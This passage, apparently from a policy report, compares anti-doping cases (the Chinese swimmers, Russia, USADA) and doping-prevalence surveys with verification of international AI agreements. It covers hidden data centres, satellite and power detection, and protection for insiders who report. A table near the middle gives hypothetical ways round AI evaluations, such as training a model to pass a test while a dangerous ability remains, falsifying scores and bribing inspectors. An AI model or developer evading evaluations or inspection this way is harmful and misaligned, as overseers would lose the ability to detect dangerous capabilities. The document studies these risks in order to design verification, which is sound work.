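Olympic Games take place on fixed dates, so an athlete who can postpone a ban until after the final gets most of the benefit of an acquittal. The federation's officials could therefore help athletes by delaying their bans, without destroying any data or declaring anyone innocent.

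### Did 23 Chinese swimmers eat contaminated food?

The Chinese case is much harder to judge, and nobody has established that the Chinese state doped the swimmers.

At a national championship in Shijiazhuang that ended on 3 January 2021, the China Anti-Doping Agency (CHINADA) collected 60 urine samples from 39 swimmers. The Beijing laboratory froze them for 30 days as a precaution against COVID-19. In mid-March it reported that 28 samples, from 23 swimmers, had tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug that WADA bans at all times and in any amount. The concentrations were tiny, between 0.1 and 1.7 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per millilitre, and 22 of the 28 were below 1.

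WADA hired Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor, to review its own conduct after the *New York Times* and ARD revealed the case in April 2024. According to his *Investigation Report* (Cottier, 2024), CHINADA told WADA about the positive tests within two days of their entry in the ADAMS database. CHINADA treated them as a single abnormal incident because the swimmers came from seven clubs in different provinces and had stayed in the same hotel.

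Chinese public authorities then took 910 samples at the hotel. They found traces of trimetazidine on carts that held seasoning containers, in a kitchen drain and in a ventilation hood. They never found out how it had got there. They could not identify any staff member who took the drug, and the nearest factory making it was more than 200 kilometres away. On 15 June CHINADA decided that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food and had broken no rule. It suspended none of them, and neither it nor WADA published the case. Several of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and some won medals. Eleven of the 23 competed again in Paris in 2024, according to Dawn.

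#### Why WADA did not appeal

WADA had until 4 August 2021 to appeal to CAS. Its fact sheet *Contamination case of swimmers from China* (2024) gives its reasons for not appealing. The drug levels were consistently low, the swimmers had different coaches, and three competitors who had stayed elsewhere tested negative. Some swimmers went from negative to positive within hours, which in WADA's view did not fit deliberate doping, even in very small doses. WADA's scientists found no firm ground in the manufacturer's data for rejecting contamination, and outside lawyers advised against an appeal. The swimming federation reached the same conclusion. WADA thought an appeal would at best have led to a finding that the swimmers had broken the rules without being at fault, and they would still have been able to compete in Tokyo.

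WADA's scientists were less confident in private. Cottier found that Olivier Rabin, the science director, had estimated that a swimmer must have swallowed "a few micrograms" (millionths of a gram) of the drug, which seemed to him high for contamination. The traces in the kitchen contained at most 0.2 nanograms per millilitre, so a swimmer would have had to swallow at least five litres at that strength to take in one microgram. But investigators took those samples about two months after the championship, and the food may have contained far more in January. Rabin's colleague Irene Mazzoni also found contamination hard to believe, but they both agreed to close the case because they could not rule it out.

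#### What the urine could show

Xavier Declèves, a pharmacologist whom Cottier consulted, did not think the chemistry favoured either side. He ruled out an effective dose during the championship, but said the same low levels could remain in the urine if a swimmer had taken normal medical doses for several days and stopped 5 to 11 days before. The switches between negative and positive were also inconclusive, because most readings were so close to the detection limit that drinking more or less water could move a swimmer across it. Declèves's answer undercuts one of WADA's main public arguments. It also means that the positive tests alone do not prove deliberate doping.

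The remaining evidence is circumstantial. Cottier thought it very unlikely that 23 swimmers from seven clubs had all taken the same drug at the same time. One of the swimmers tested positive on all three days but had been negative on 22 December. If this swimmer took the drug deliberately, they must have started after that test and stopped by about 28 December, which Cottier called just about possible.

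In *Shortcomings of Cottier Report*, the United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) replies that an organised doping programme would also produce many positives at once, and that athletes who stay together may dope together. It also points out that nearly everyone had stayed in that one hotel, which weakens the argument from the three negative swimmers who stayed elsewhere. If the choice of hotel had made no difference, three swimmers picked at random from the 39 would all have been negative about 6% of the time, so the three negatives are only weak evidence that the hotel mattered.

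#### Who had to prove what

Normally an athlete has to show how the drug entered her body to avoid the consequences of a positive test. CHINADA instead looked for an innocent explanation itself, and it never formally notified the swimmers of their positive tests or held hearings. A sports law specialist who advised Cottier called the failure to notify them a fundamental breach of the rules, and Cottier agreed that CHINADA had not followed the procedure. WADA accepts this too, although it says that swimmers under pandemic restrictions could hardly have investigated a distant hotel.

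The reversal mattered when WADA considered an appeal, because the swimmers had not had to prove contamination and WADA would have had to argue against it using a file that the Chinese authorities had compiled. Cottier reasoned that doubts alone were not enough and that WADA would have needed evidence for another explanation at least as plausible as contamination.

Cottier nevertheless considered the decision not to appeal reasonable and found no sign of bias or political interference. He checked a suspicious-looking telephone call in which China's vice-minister of sport raised the case with WADA's director general the day after CHINADA's decision. Documents showed that they had arranged the call to discuss the Beijing laboratory. He criticised WADA for being too passive and called its silence "curious". It did not comment on CHINADA's draft decision, never challenged the breach of procedure,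 and kept no proper file.

WADA could point out that it had never appealed in earlier cases of group contamination, including one in which 109 under-17 footballers tested positive at a tournament in Mexico in 2011. But those cases involved drugs that farmers in some regions give to livestock, and trimetazidine is not a livestock drug.

#### What critics still want to know

Cottier's conclusions are limited by his mandate, which covered WADA's conduct and not whether the swimmers had doped. He did not interview the WADA staff who made the decision. He learned that the Beijing laboratory still had the samples but decided against testing them again, because nobody had alleged that they were false. USADA objects that he took CHINADA's account of the hotel on trust. It also says he ignored an earlier whistleblower who had told WADA about systematic use of trimetazidine in China, during an investigation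 that WADA closed in 2020. In USADA's view, WADA had an alternative to an appeal, since the Code allowed it to order CHINADA to handle the cases properly.

CHINADA (2024) rejected any reopening of the case and accused USADA of political motives. It said it had sent 33,398 samples to foreign laboratories between 2018 and 2023, or between 12% and 37% of its samples each year. Sending samples abroad guards against a laboratory that hides positives, but it does not show how the drug reached these swimmers. CHINADA (2024) welcomed Cottier's final report, saying it made clear that this was group contamination. Cottier had not gone that far, and his expert could not choose between the two explanations.

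China reported its positive tests more openly than Russia did. The Beijing laboratory entered them in ADAMS, and CHINADA drew WADA's attention to them. A cover-up like Moscow's would have stopped the results from getting that far. If there was any favouritism, it came later, when the national agency decided what the results meant.

The dispute has since moved towards how WADA governs itself. ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'* (2024) reports that WADA's executive committee asked a working group to look at poor record-keeping and the rules for group contamination. The committee later approved the group's recommendations. In *Testimony of Dr. Rahul Gupta* (June 2025), Gupta told a US Senate subcommittee that WADA had never informed the executive committee about the swimmers. Gupta was a party to the dispute, as he had represented the United States on that committee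 and had withheld the country's dues.

Walsh, McDermott and Bloodworth (2026) argue in *Public enough* that the Code gives WADA wide discretion with few rules on how to use it. They propose a public interest test like the one many prosecutors apply, which would require WADA to explain decisions such as whether to appeal. Cottier found only a chain of emails, and no formal document recording why WADA had closed the swimmers' case.

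### American officials have excused positives too

CHINADA's complaint about double standards has some historical basis. Until USADA took over in 2000, the US Olympic Committee ran much of the testing of American athletes, decided whether to believe their explanations, and sent the team to the Games. In 2003 Wade Exum, the committee's former director of drug control, released documents about more than 100 Americans who had tested positive between 1988 and 2000. Nineteen of them had won Olympic medals.

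The best-known case was that of the sprinter Carl Lewis, who tested positive for stimulants at the 1988 Olympic trials. The committee first disqualified him, then accepted that he had taken them by accident in a herbal supplement, and he won two gold medals in Seoul. Exum saw this as a cover-up, but he had also sued the committee, and a court had dismissed his case for lack of evidence. The international athletics federation reviewed Lewis's results in 2003 and said that the committee had been right to clear him under the rules of the time, because the amounts were so small. The documents show that a body with an interest in winning medals judged its own athletes in private, though they do not prove that every athlete it cleared was cleared improperly.

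In August 2024 WADA accused USADA of letting at least three athletes who had committed serious doping offences keep competing for years while they worked as undercover informants. One, who had admitted taking steroids and EPO, competed until retirement without a ban or a public finding. WADA said it had learned of the practice only in 2021 and had ordered USADA to stop.

USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart, defended it as a way to reach traffickers and others behind organised doping, and said the rules provided for athletes who gave such help. The Code does let authorities suspend part of a ban in return for substantial assistance. The two agencies disagree about whether an athlete may keep competing before any ban is imposed. The argument over the Chinese swimmers explains why WADA made its accusation when it did, but doesn't show that the accusation is wrong.

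CHINADA's own example was the American sprinter Erriyon Knighton, who tested positive for the steroid trenbolone in 2024 and blamed contaminated meat. USADA brought a case against him, but an independent arbitrator accepted his explanation. CHINADA doubted the explanation and wrongly wrote that USADA had decided not to ban him. WADA and World Athletics appealed, and in September 2025 the arbitrators at CAS, who also doubted the explanation, banned him for four years.

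### Four ways round a test

These cases fall into four types, which differ in what an outsider could have found afterwards. The AI examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Type | Cases in sport | What an outsider could find | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening before the official test | East Germany; Russian athletes before competitions abroad | Almost nothing at the competition, because the official results are true | A developer tests several versions of a model in private and submits only one that passes |
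| Falsifying results | Russia | A sample or an older record that contradicts the official result | An evaluator changes a failing score before sending it to the international inspectorate |
| Lenient use of lawful discretion | The US Olympic Committee; alleged against CHINADA and USADA | A true positive and the reasons for excusing it, if anyone releases the file | A national authority accepts that a faulty meter explains a training run above the limit, and closes the case |
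| Capture of the supervisor | The international athletics federation | Unexplained delays and payments | An inspector takes money to hold back a finding until the company has released its model |

Screening transfers least neatly to AI. An athlete who passes after a private test has usually kept the benefit of the drug, whereas a developer who privately finds a dangerous ability and removes it has done what the agreement was for. But a developer can also use private tests to train a model to pass that particular evaluation while the ability remains. The inspector would see a pass in both cases and would need the results of the versions the developer did not submit to tell them apart.

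## Why did routine testing miss organised cheating?

In 2023, laboratories reported results for 288,865 samples from athletes and found signs of doping in 0.80% of them, up from 0.77% in 2022, according to Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. A rate that low could mean that few athletes dope, or that the tests miss most of those who do. To tell which, researchers need an estimate of doping that does not depend on the tests, and they usually get one by surveying athletes in a way that makes it safe to admit doping.

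### Asking the athletes

The best-known attempt took place in 2011, with funding from WADA. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys of 1,202 athletes at the world athletics championships in Daegu, South Korea, and 965 at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. About 93% of those approached agreed to take part.

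Each athlete took a tablet computer and thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete was asked a harmless question about whether that person was born in the first half of the year. If it fell on the 11th or later, the athlete was asked whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a "yes" or a "no" and never learned which question it answered, so a "yes" did not incriminate the athlete.

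The method still gives an estimate for the whole group, because the spread of birthdays across a large group is predictable. Out of every 1,000 athletes, about 329 should get the harmless question, and half of those, 164.5 on average, should answer yes. Any other yes answers must come from the 671 who get the doping question. The Daegu result corresponds to about 457.1 yes answers per 1,000 athletes, which leaves 292.6 from the doping question, or 43.6% of the 671.

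The estimate for Doha was even higher, at 57.1%. But only 2 of the 440 athletes tested in Daegu (0.5%) and 24 of the 670 tested in Doha (3.6%) were positive.

Ulrich and his co-authors noticed that the fastest respondents answered yes unusually often. Athletes had to press "yes" twice to open the survey, and some may have kept pressing it. When the researchers excluded the fastest 30% or more of respondents, the doping estimates fell to 30–31% in Daegu and 45–49% in Doha. They treat these figures as lower bounds because an athlete who dopes has more reason to hide it than a clean athlete has to confess falsely.

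### How far to trust the survey

Andrea Petróczi, who helped write the 2018 paper, later led the main challenge to it. She and her colleagues had tried a second method at the same two events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement is true half the time, so a group with no dopers should average two, and doping should push the average up. The averages were 1.80 in Daegu and 1.95 in Doha, so the method produced negative estimates of doping at both events.

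Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) explained this in *Hidden figures* by supposing that some athletes had not followed the instructions (about 32% in Daegu and 10% in Doha). After allowing for that, they estimated that 21.2% had doped in Daegu and 10.6% in Doha, both with wide margins of error.

Petróczi's method did badly on a question with a roughly known answer. Other studies find that about 70% of elite athletes take vitamins or other legal supplements. The birthday-question survey gave 70.1% in Doha, but Petróczi's method gave 8.6%. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues reply in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (2023) that athletes had to count the true statements in their heads. If some of them lost track, the same answers fit doping rates of 36.7% and 39.9%. This model fits the Doha answers better than Petróczi's does, but the Daegu answers worse.

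The supplement result is a good reason to prefer the original survey, but the 43.6% figure is still uncertain. Random answers pull that survey's estimate towards 50%, which is a concern because the two results lie on either side of 50%. Random answers probably can't explain the whole result, though. If only 14% of the Daegu athletes had doped, about four in five would have had to answer at random to produce 43.6%.

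The 14% comes from the newest pooled estimate, *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026), which combined 34 studies with about 46,000 participants. Among competitive athletes in samples covering several sports, an estimated 14.1% had doped in the past year and 22.6% at some point in their lives. These athletes ranged from schoolboys to internationals and were mostly European, so we would expect a lower figure than at a world championship. Where researchers checked, an average of 29% of respondents had not followed the instructions. Petróczi also co-wrote this study, so it is not a fully independent check on the dispute.

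The dispute makes little difference to how we judge the tests in Daegu. If the athletes who gave samples there were typical, about 93 of the 440 had doped in the previous year on Petróczi's figure, or about 132 on Ulrich's lower bound, and testers caught two. Doha is less clear, because on Petróczi's figure about 71 of the 670 had doped and testers caught 24, or about a third. Neither survey measures how common doping is now.

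### Why an honest test misses most doping

Timing explains part of the gap. The survey asked about a whole year, but Sagoe and colleagues explain that a test can detect only certain substances, and only for a short time after the athlete takes them. The benefit can last much longer, because muscle built with steroids in the spring is still there in August. An athlete who knows the test date can stop doping early enough to pass, as East Germany's doctors arranged.

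No-notice tests are the main answer to this, but they work only if athletes are where they said they would be. Under the Code, three missed tests or filing failures within twelve months are a violation. An athlete who has just taken a banned drug can therefore choose not to answer the door once, and perhaps twice, without reaching that limit.

*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found no more doping in high-risk sports than in others, although athletes in high-risk sports are tested the most. The extra testing may deter them, and a test that deters doping is useful even if it catches no one. This explanation is a guess from a single comparison, which relies on athletes' own reports.

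The blood profile in the biological passport makes doping detectable for longer by looking for its effects on the body. The extra red blood cells that EPO produces remain for weeks after the hormone has gone. A transfusion also disturbs the balance between young and old cells. Testers take blood several times a year and compare each reading with the range expected from that athlete's earlier readings. Athletics adopted the profile in 2011 (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, 2020). Blood data from the sport suggested that about 14% of athletes were doping, far more than the 1–2% who tested positive.

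Factors other than doping can distort the profile, and sports authorities use it mainly in endurance sports. In a 2011 study cited by Ulrich and colleagues, Ashenden and colleagues found that its markers did not flag very small doses of EPO. The profile also depends on officials to act on suspicious readings, and leaders of world athletics were taking money from Russian athletes to delay such cases.

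### What suppression does to the odds

The discussion so far has assumed that honest people carry out and report the tests. A state that controls the laboratory can also suppress positive results, as Russia did in Moscow, and simple arithmetic shows how much difference that makes.

Let *s* be the chance that one test catches an athlete who is doping, and *c* the chance that someone suppresses the result. A test then leads to a reported positive with probability *s*(1 − *c*). The athlete escapes *n* tests only by escaping every one of them, so

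chance of at least one reported positive = 1 − (1 − *s*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

With *s* = 0.2, each test catches one doper in five, and the results are as follows.

| Number of tests | Nothing suppressed (*c* = 0) | 90% suppressed (*c* = 0.9) | Everything suppressed (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 50 | above 0.99 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.87 | 0 |

The first column of results supports routine testing, since even a poor test will catch most dopers if testers repeat it often enough. With 90% suppression, it takes about 110 tests to match the detection chance of ten tests without suppression. With full suppression, no number of tests is enough. One test at a laboratory the cheats do not control has a 0.20 chance of catching a doper, which is higher than the chance from ten tests at a laboratory that hides nine positives in ten.

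An *s* of 0.2 may be too high. Two positives among roughly 100 dopers in Daegu would put *s* nearer 0.02 for a championship test, and ten honest tests would then also have only a 0.18 chance of catching a doper. A low *s* and a *c* of 1 look the same from outside, but better chemistry can help only with the low *s*.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but in practice a doper who escapes one test is more likely to escape the next. Suppose half of all dopers use a method that the test never detects and the other half face an *s* of 0.4. The average *s* is still 0.2, but ten honest tests now catch only 50% of dopers instead of 89%.

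Suppression is even less random, since the Moscow laboratory favoured the best Russian athletes. If officials always protect 90% of dopers and never protect the rest, ten tests each will catch about 9% of dopers, and a thousand tests each will catch at most 10%. The athletes who escape are also the likely medal winners, whom testers most want to catch.

An organised programme can change every term in the formula. East Germany screened its athletes before departure, which brought *s* close to zero at the competition. Moscow pushed *c* towards 1. A national agency that decides whom to test could keep *n* small for the athletes it wants to protect.

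### The same sum in a data centre

The comparison with AI in what follows is an analogy, but the arithmetic carries over directly. Suppose a developer declares a data centre with 1,000 racks of chips and secretly uses 20 of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors choose 100 racks at random and check what each is doing. The chance that they miss all 20 is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (881/981) ≈ 0.12

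so they find at least one with probability 0.88. That is a good return for checking a tenth of the site. It assumes that an inspector always recognises a misused rack, and that the developer cannot move the work once it knows which racks she has picked. If she recognises only half of them, the probability falls to about 0.64.

If the developer instead puts the 20 racks in an undeclared building, the inspectors have no chance of finding them, even if they check all 1,000 declared racks. An undeclared building has the same effect as a *c* of 1. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two tasks, accounting for the work done in known data centres and verifying that nobody has hidden others.

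Drug testers can find athletes more easily than inspectors can find hidden data centres. A federation knows that an athlete exists because she has to compete, and whereabouts rules require her to report her location. A hidden data centre can operate without any public appearance, and its operator has not declared its address.

### Looking for a building nobody has declared

Sales records are a natural place to start, because every advanced chip has a maker and a first buyer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips and would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.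 A million chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt and be very hard to hide, but a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each might not be.

Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. The buildings Epoch has located house only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

The best clue to a data centre from above is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

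Whether this is good enough depends on the limit in the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to forbid training runs above a fixed size, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The times below assume, as in the earlier training example, that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Chips at the hidden site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
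|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | 790 years |

Inspectors could probably use satellites to enforce the loosest limit, because a developer would need a very large site to break it in any useful time. They could not enforce the strictest limit this way, because a developer could break it in a month with a site the size of a small hotel. As algorithms improve, the limit also has to fall to keep the same effect, so inspectors have to find smaller sites.

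Heat and electricity give further clues. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because the chips give off so much heat (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). Scher and Thiergart add that a data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). But they doubt that satellites could tell an AI data centre from any other kind, and think it may be hard even to tell one from a factory.

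Data centres use electricity steadily day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. At 10 MW, the list of possible sites is short enough to work through. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres of that size worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, which is probably an undercount. A 0.1 MW data centre is hidden among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

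These methods also differ in how much they depend on the suspected state. Satellites can be used without its permission. Aircraft can capture more detail but need access to its airspace. Electricity records normally come from a utility, and a government that is hiding a data centre may be able to alter them, which brings back the problem of *c*. Wasil and colleagues mention that spies could obtain the grid data instead. Sales records are hardest to suppress when the chips come from abroad, so they would be a weaker check on a country that makes its own.

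Once a building looks suspicious, an inspector has to go inside. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, which an inspector can demand at short notice. These are the closest equivalent to a no-notice doping test, but they are a way of confirming a suspicion, because the inspector must already know which building to visit. The notice must also be very short. Visa formalities gave the Moscow laboratory advance warning in 2014, and a developer with a few days' warning could switch off or wipe the machines.

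### Limits that the proposals admit

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that finding hidden sites is the weakest part of the scheme. Their figure of 10,000 chips is based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide sites. If a state is trying to, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They leave out consumer graphics cards, which might also be usable for training.

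Their best hope is to stop new chips from going missing, so that inspectors have to search only once, when the agreement begins. They think this is technically possible today because so few companies can make the parts. Three firms produce the high-speed memory, and one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. The first search would still have to find chips that owners have already bought, which have the patchiest records.

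They also leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Judging by McLaren's reports, this is the central difficulty, because Russia had good rules and a national agency to enforce them.

Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a less robust supplement to their main methods. They expect that developers could get round the technical checks on chips until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work need much less preparation, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective all three are. The size of a site also affects these methods, because a smaller site employs fewer people who might talk.

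## Who exposed the cheating, and would insiders expose a broken AI agreement?

Insiders exposed the Russian doping programme, with help from journalists. The first insider warned WADA in 2010, more than four years before the agency opened an inquiry. Others followed, but WADA did very little with what they told it. Several proposals for AI agreements rely on staff to report what satellites and chip sensors miss, and they too could fail if whoever receives the reports doesn't act on them.

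### Warnings that went nowhere

Vitaly Stepanov worked in RUSADA's education department. At the Vancouver Winter Olympics in February 2010, he told WADA officials that coaches were doping his wife, the 800-metre runner Yuliya Stepanova, and many other leading athletes. He also said that RUSADA helped hide positive tests, according to Play the Game's *Ten years of trouble for a whistleblower couple on the run* (2024). By his own count, he sent WADA 200 emails and 50 letters, and WADA answered that it had no power to investigate inside Russia (Sports Illustrated's *'60 Minutes:' WADA received 200 emails from whistleblower* (2016)). The Moscow Times reported that a WADA spokesman later confirmed his story.

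David Howman, then WADA's director general, remembered thinking "We can't be the police", according to a *New York Times* investigation that the Deccan Herald reprinted. But he hired an investigator, Jack Robertson, a twenty-year veteran of the US Drug Enforcement Administration who started work on doping cases in September 2011. Robertson told ProPublica that he investigated Russia for three years, kept asking for staff and could not compel anyone to talk.

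The second warning came in December 2012 from Darya Pishchalnikova, who had won a silver medal in the discus at the London Olympics. She emailed WADA to say that she had taken banned drugs on the instructions of Russian officials. She named Rodchenkov, said his laboratory was replacing athletes' urine with clean urine, and offered proof. A WADA lawyer forwarded her email to three senior officials and called the accusations "relatively precise".

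She was an awkward witness because she had a strong reason to trade information for leniency. The international athletics federation had suspended her on 31 October after a positive test in Lausanne. It was her second offence and she faced a life ban (The Moscow Times' *Olympian Fails Drug Test, Now Faces Life Ban* (2012)). But WADA could have checked her main claim without trusting her. The Lausanne laboratory still held the eight other athletes' samples that Rodchenkov had tampered with, and for about three months after her email, anyone who tested the B bottles could have found the substitution she described.

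WADA forwarded the email instead. The *New York Times* reported that the recipients were athletics officials, including Russians she had accused. WADA told the Sports Integrity Initiative that it had followed protocol by sending the email to the international federation, which then passed it to the Russian one. Even on WADA's account, the protocol was bad, because Valentin Balakhnichev, whom the Paris court later convicted over the sale of protection from bans, held office in both federations.

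In April 2013 the Russian federation banned Pishchalnikova for ten years (Sky Sports' *Darya Pishchalnikova has been given a 10-year doping ban* (2013)). The *Mail on Sunday* later alleged that Mutko, the sports minister, had offered her a shorter ban if she withdrew her claims. The Sports Integrity Initiative finds it odd that she would have agreed to withdraw them unless she expected a ban shorter than ten years.

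Yuliya Stepanova wrote to WADA on 27 February 2013 (*Russland und Doping*), listing what she had taken and who had directed it (SBS's *WADA knew about Russian doping*). That year she received a two-year ban because of her blood profile. Also in 2013, two British journalists published a report on doping and bribery in Russian athletics and sent their findings to WADA and the IOC. Neither organization reacted, according to Play the Game.

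### Why WADA held back

WADA says its rules prevented it from acting on the Stepanovs' information. The Code gave it no explicit power to investigate until January 2015, and its spokesman told Play the Game that the old rules would have obliged it to pass the information to RUSADA or the international federation, the bodies the Stepanovs were accusing. This fairly explains why WADA didn't send investigators to Moscow, but it is less convincing as a reason for doing nothing, because WADA announced its first inquiry into Russia on 16 December 2014, two weeks before the new power took effect.

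WADA also got its money and board members from the governments and sports bodies it was supposed to supervise. Arne Ljungqvist, its vice-president from 2008 to 2013, said he had repeatedly raised concerns about Russia but that the subject was "too politically infected". According to the WADA Independent Commission's *The Independent Commission Report #1* (2015), Natalia Zhelanova, the sports ministry official whom McLaren later identified as an early go-between for the Moscow laboratory, sat on WADA's finance and administration committee. The commission also found that WADA's compliance audits were few, rudimentary and based on what the national bodies said about themselves.

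### A television film forces an inquiry

In 2014 Robertson got Howman's permission to share information with Hajo Seppelt, a reporter for the German broadcaster ARD. Robertson told ProPublica that he wanted a story so sensational that WADA would have to pay for an investigation. He also put the Stepanovs in touch with Seppelt. Stepanova had secretly recorded athletes, coaches and officials, and ARD broadcast her recordings on 3 December. In one, the runner Mariya Savinova says that "everyone in Russia is on pharma".

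Robertson says that even then WADA's president, Craig Reedie, also an IOC vice-president, hoped to settle the matter quietly with the Russians. At Howman's suggestion, Robertson asked USADA's Travis Tygart to pressure Reedie, and Tygart sent a sharp letter on 8 December. WADA replies that it launched a $1.4 million investigation within seven business days of the film. Both accounts can be true, and in both WADA acted only after the film.

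Richard Pound, WADA's first president, led the three-member commission. The other members were McLaren and Günter Younger, a German police officer who specialised in cybercrime. The commission's main witnesses had doped, and one had paid through a go-between to have a positive test concealed, so it looked for evidence that did not depend on their honesty. For example, it compared the recordings with athletes' blood profiles. The runner Kristina Ugarova talks on tape about steroids her coach had given her, and her blood values from June 2012 were outside the limits that should contain 99% of readings. Two of the three experts who reviewed Savinova's blood profile judged it "likely doping".

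The commission also set aside claims for which it found too little evidence, such as one athlete's statement that 99% of the national team doped.

The report, published on 9 November 2015, called for WADA to declare RUSADA and the Russian athletics federation non-compliant and to withdraw the Moscow laboratory's accreditation. It placed Rodchenkov "at the heart of" the cover-up and found that he had asked for money to hide positive tests. But the commission could not corroborate the claim that the sports ministry directly controlled the laboratory's results, and Pound later said it had found no concrete evidence that the state manipulated doping control.

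The missing evidence came from Rodchenkov himself. He moved to the United States after the report, and in May 2016 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* and the *New York Times* made his account public. WADA then appointed McLaren. Reedie said that WADA had no concrete evidence of state involvement until their stories appeared. Robertson disagrees. He says Rodchenkov had already admitted to WADA's science director that the Moscow laboratory swapped samples, and Robertson had the admission put in writing for Pound's commission. He also objects to waiting for concrete evidence, because an investigator is supposed to start from an allegation and look for evidence. He is right, because an inspectorate that waits for proof before it investigates will always need a journalist to find that proof.

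### What disclosure cost the witnesses

The Stepanovs left Russia with their young son days before the film. By the time SBS reported on them, they had moved nine times and were living under assumed names. The sports minister told Pound's commission that he was disgusted with the whistleblowers and that they had no right to make the recordings. Robertson says Stepanova had been paid as a police officer, a job she never did, and lost that salary when she spoke out.

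She also lost her chance to run at the 2016 Olympics. The IOC let many Russians compete but excluded any who had served a doping ban, as she had. Two people familiar with the decision told ProPublica they believed the IOC had designed the rule to keep her out.

The couple moved from Germany to the United States in 2016 on tourist visas. Spencer Harris, a professor of sport management and a friend of theirs, says WADA's commission and its security consultant had told them that Germany was unsafe and that WADA would take care of everything. The couple applied for asylum in 2016 and were still waiting in April 2024. WADA declined to discuss its support for individual whistleblowers.

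Rodchenkov lives under 24-hour protection in the United States, according to The Insider's *Olympic deception*. In February 2016, two former senior RUSADA officials, Vyacheslav Sinyov and Nikita Kamaev, died in Moscow within ten days of each other. Their deaths remain unexplained, though Rodchenkov has said he has no doubt that both men were killed. Whatever the cause, the deaths could frighten other potential witnesses.

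### What sport changed

The Code that took effect in 2015 gave WADA explicit power to investigate. WADA started a whistleblowing programme in 2016 and in 2017 opened Speak Up, a secure website for reports about athletes or anti-doping organisations. A separate unit has handled confidential sources since 2018. WADA says Speak Up receives about 150 tips a year and has been "remarkably successful". The number of tips shows that people know about the website, but not how many tips led to a case or whether any came from inside a state-run programme.

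The United States went further with the Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act of 2020, which makes it a crime to conspire to dope athletes at major international competitions. Tygart says the Act protects whistleblowers partly because of how the Stepanovs were treated. The first person convicted under it, Texas therapist Eric Lira, pleaded guilty in 2023 to supplying drugs to athletes before the Tokyo Olympics. His case shows that prosecutors can use the Act against a supplier in the United States, though they would find it much harder to reach an official in Moscow.

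### Reporting on a state that is watching

The AI proposals do not draw on the Russian case, so the comparison from here on is an analogy. But they start from the similar problem that an employee may have to report her own government.

Existing law mostly protects AI workers from their employers. A California law signed in September 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would ban retaliation across the industry. Such laws help when a company is the wrongdoer and the state wants to know, but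 they would do little for an engineer on a secret government project, whose government might treat her report as espionage.

Baker and colleagues start with how an insider could get a message out. Encrypted email is no help if her employer has tampered with her computer or has a camera behind her desk. They suggest that the agreement should require each developer to regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could pick out the person who had talked. But the developer might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The inspectors could compare the visitors with publication records and test whether they know what their jobs require. An impostor could also report the deception.

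An employee who has not noticed a violation may still know something that contradicts her employer's declarations. Baker and colleagues describe a simple way to find out. The developer loads its declarations onto a computer in a room that both sides have secured, and the employee reads the parts about her own work. A representative of each side watches her, but neither can see the screen, so the inspector does not learn the developer's secrets and the developer cannot tell which lines made her pause.

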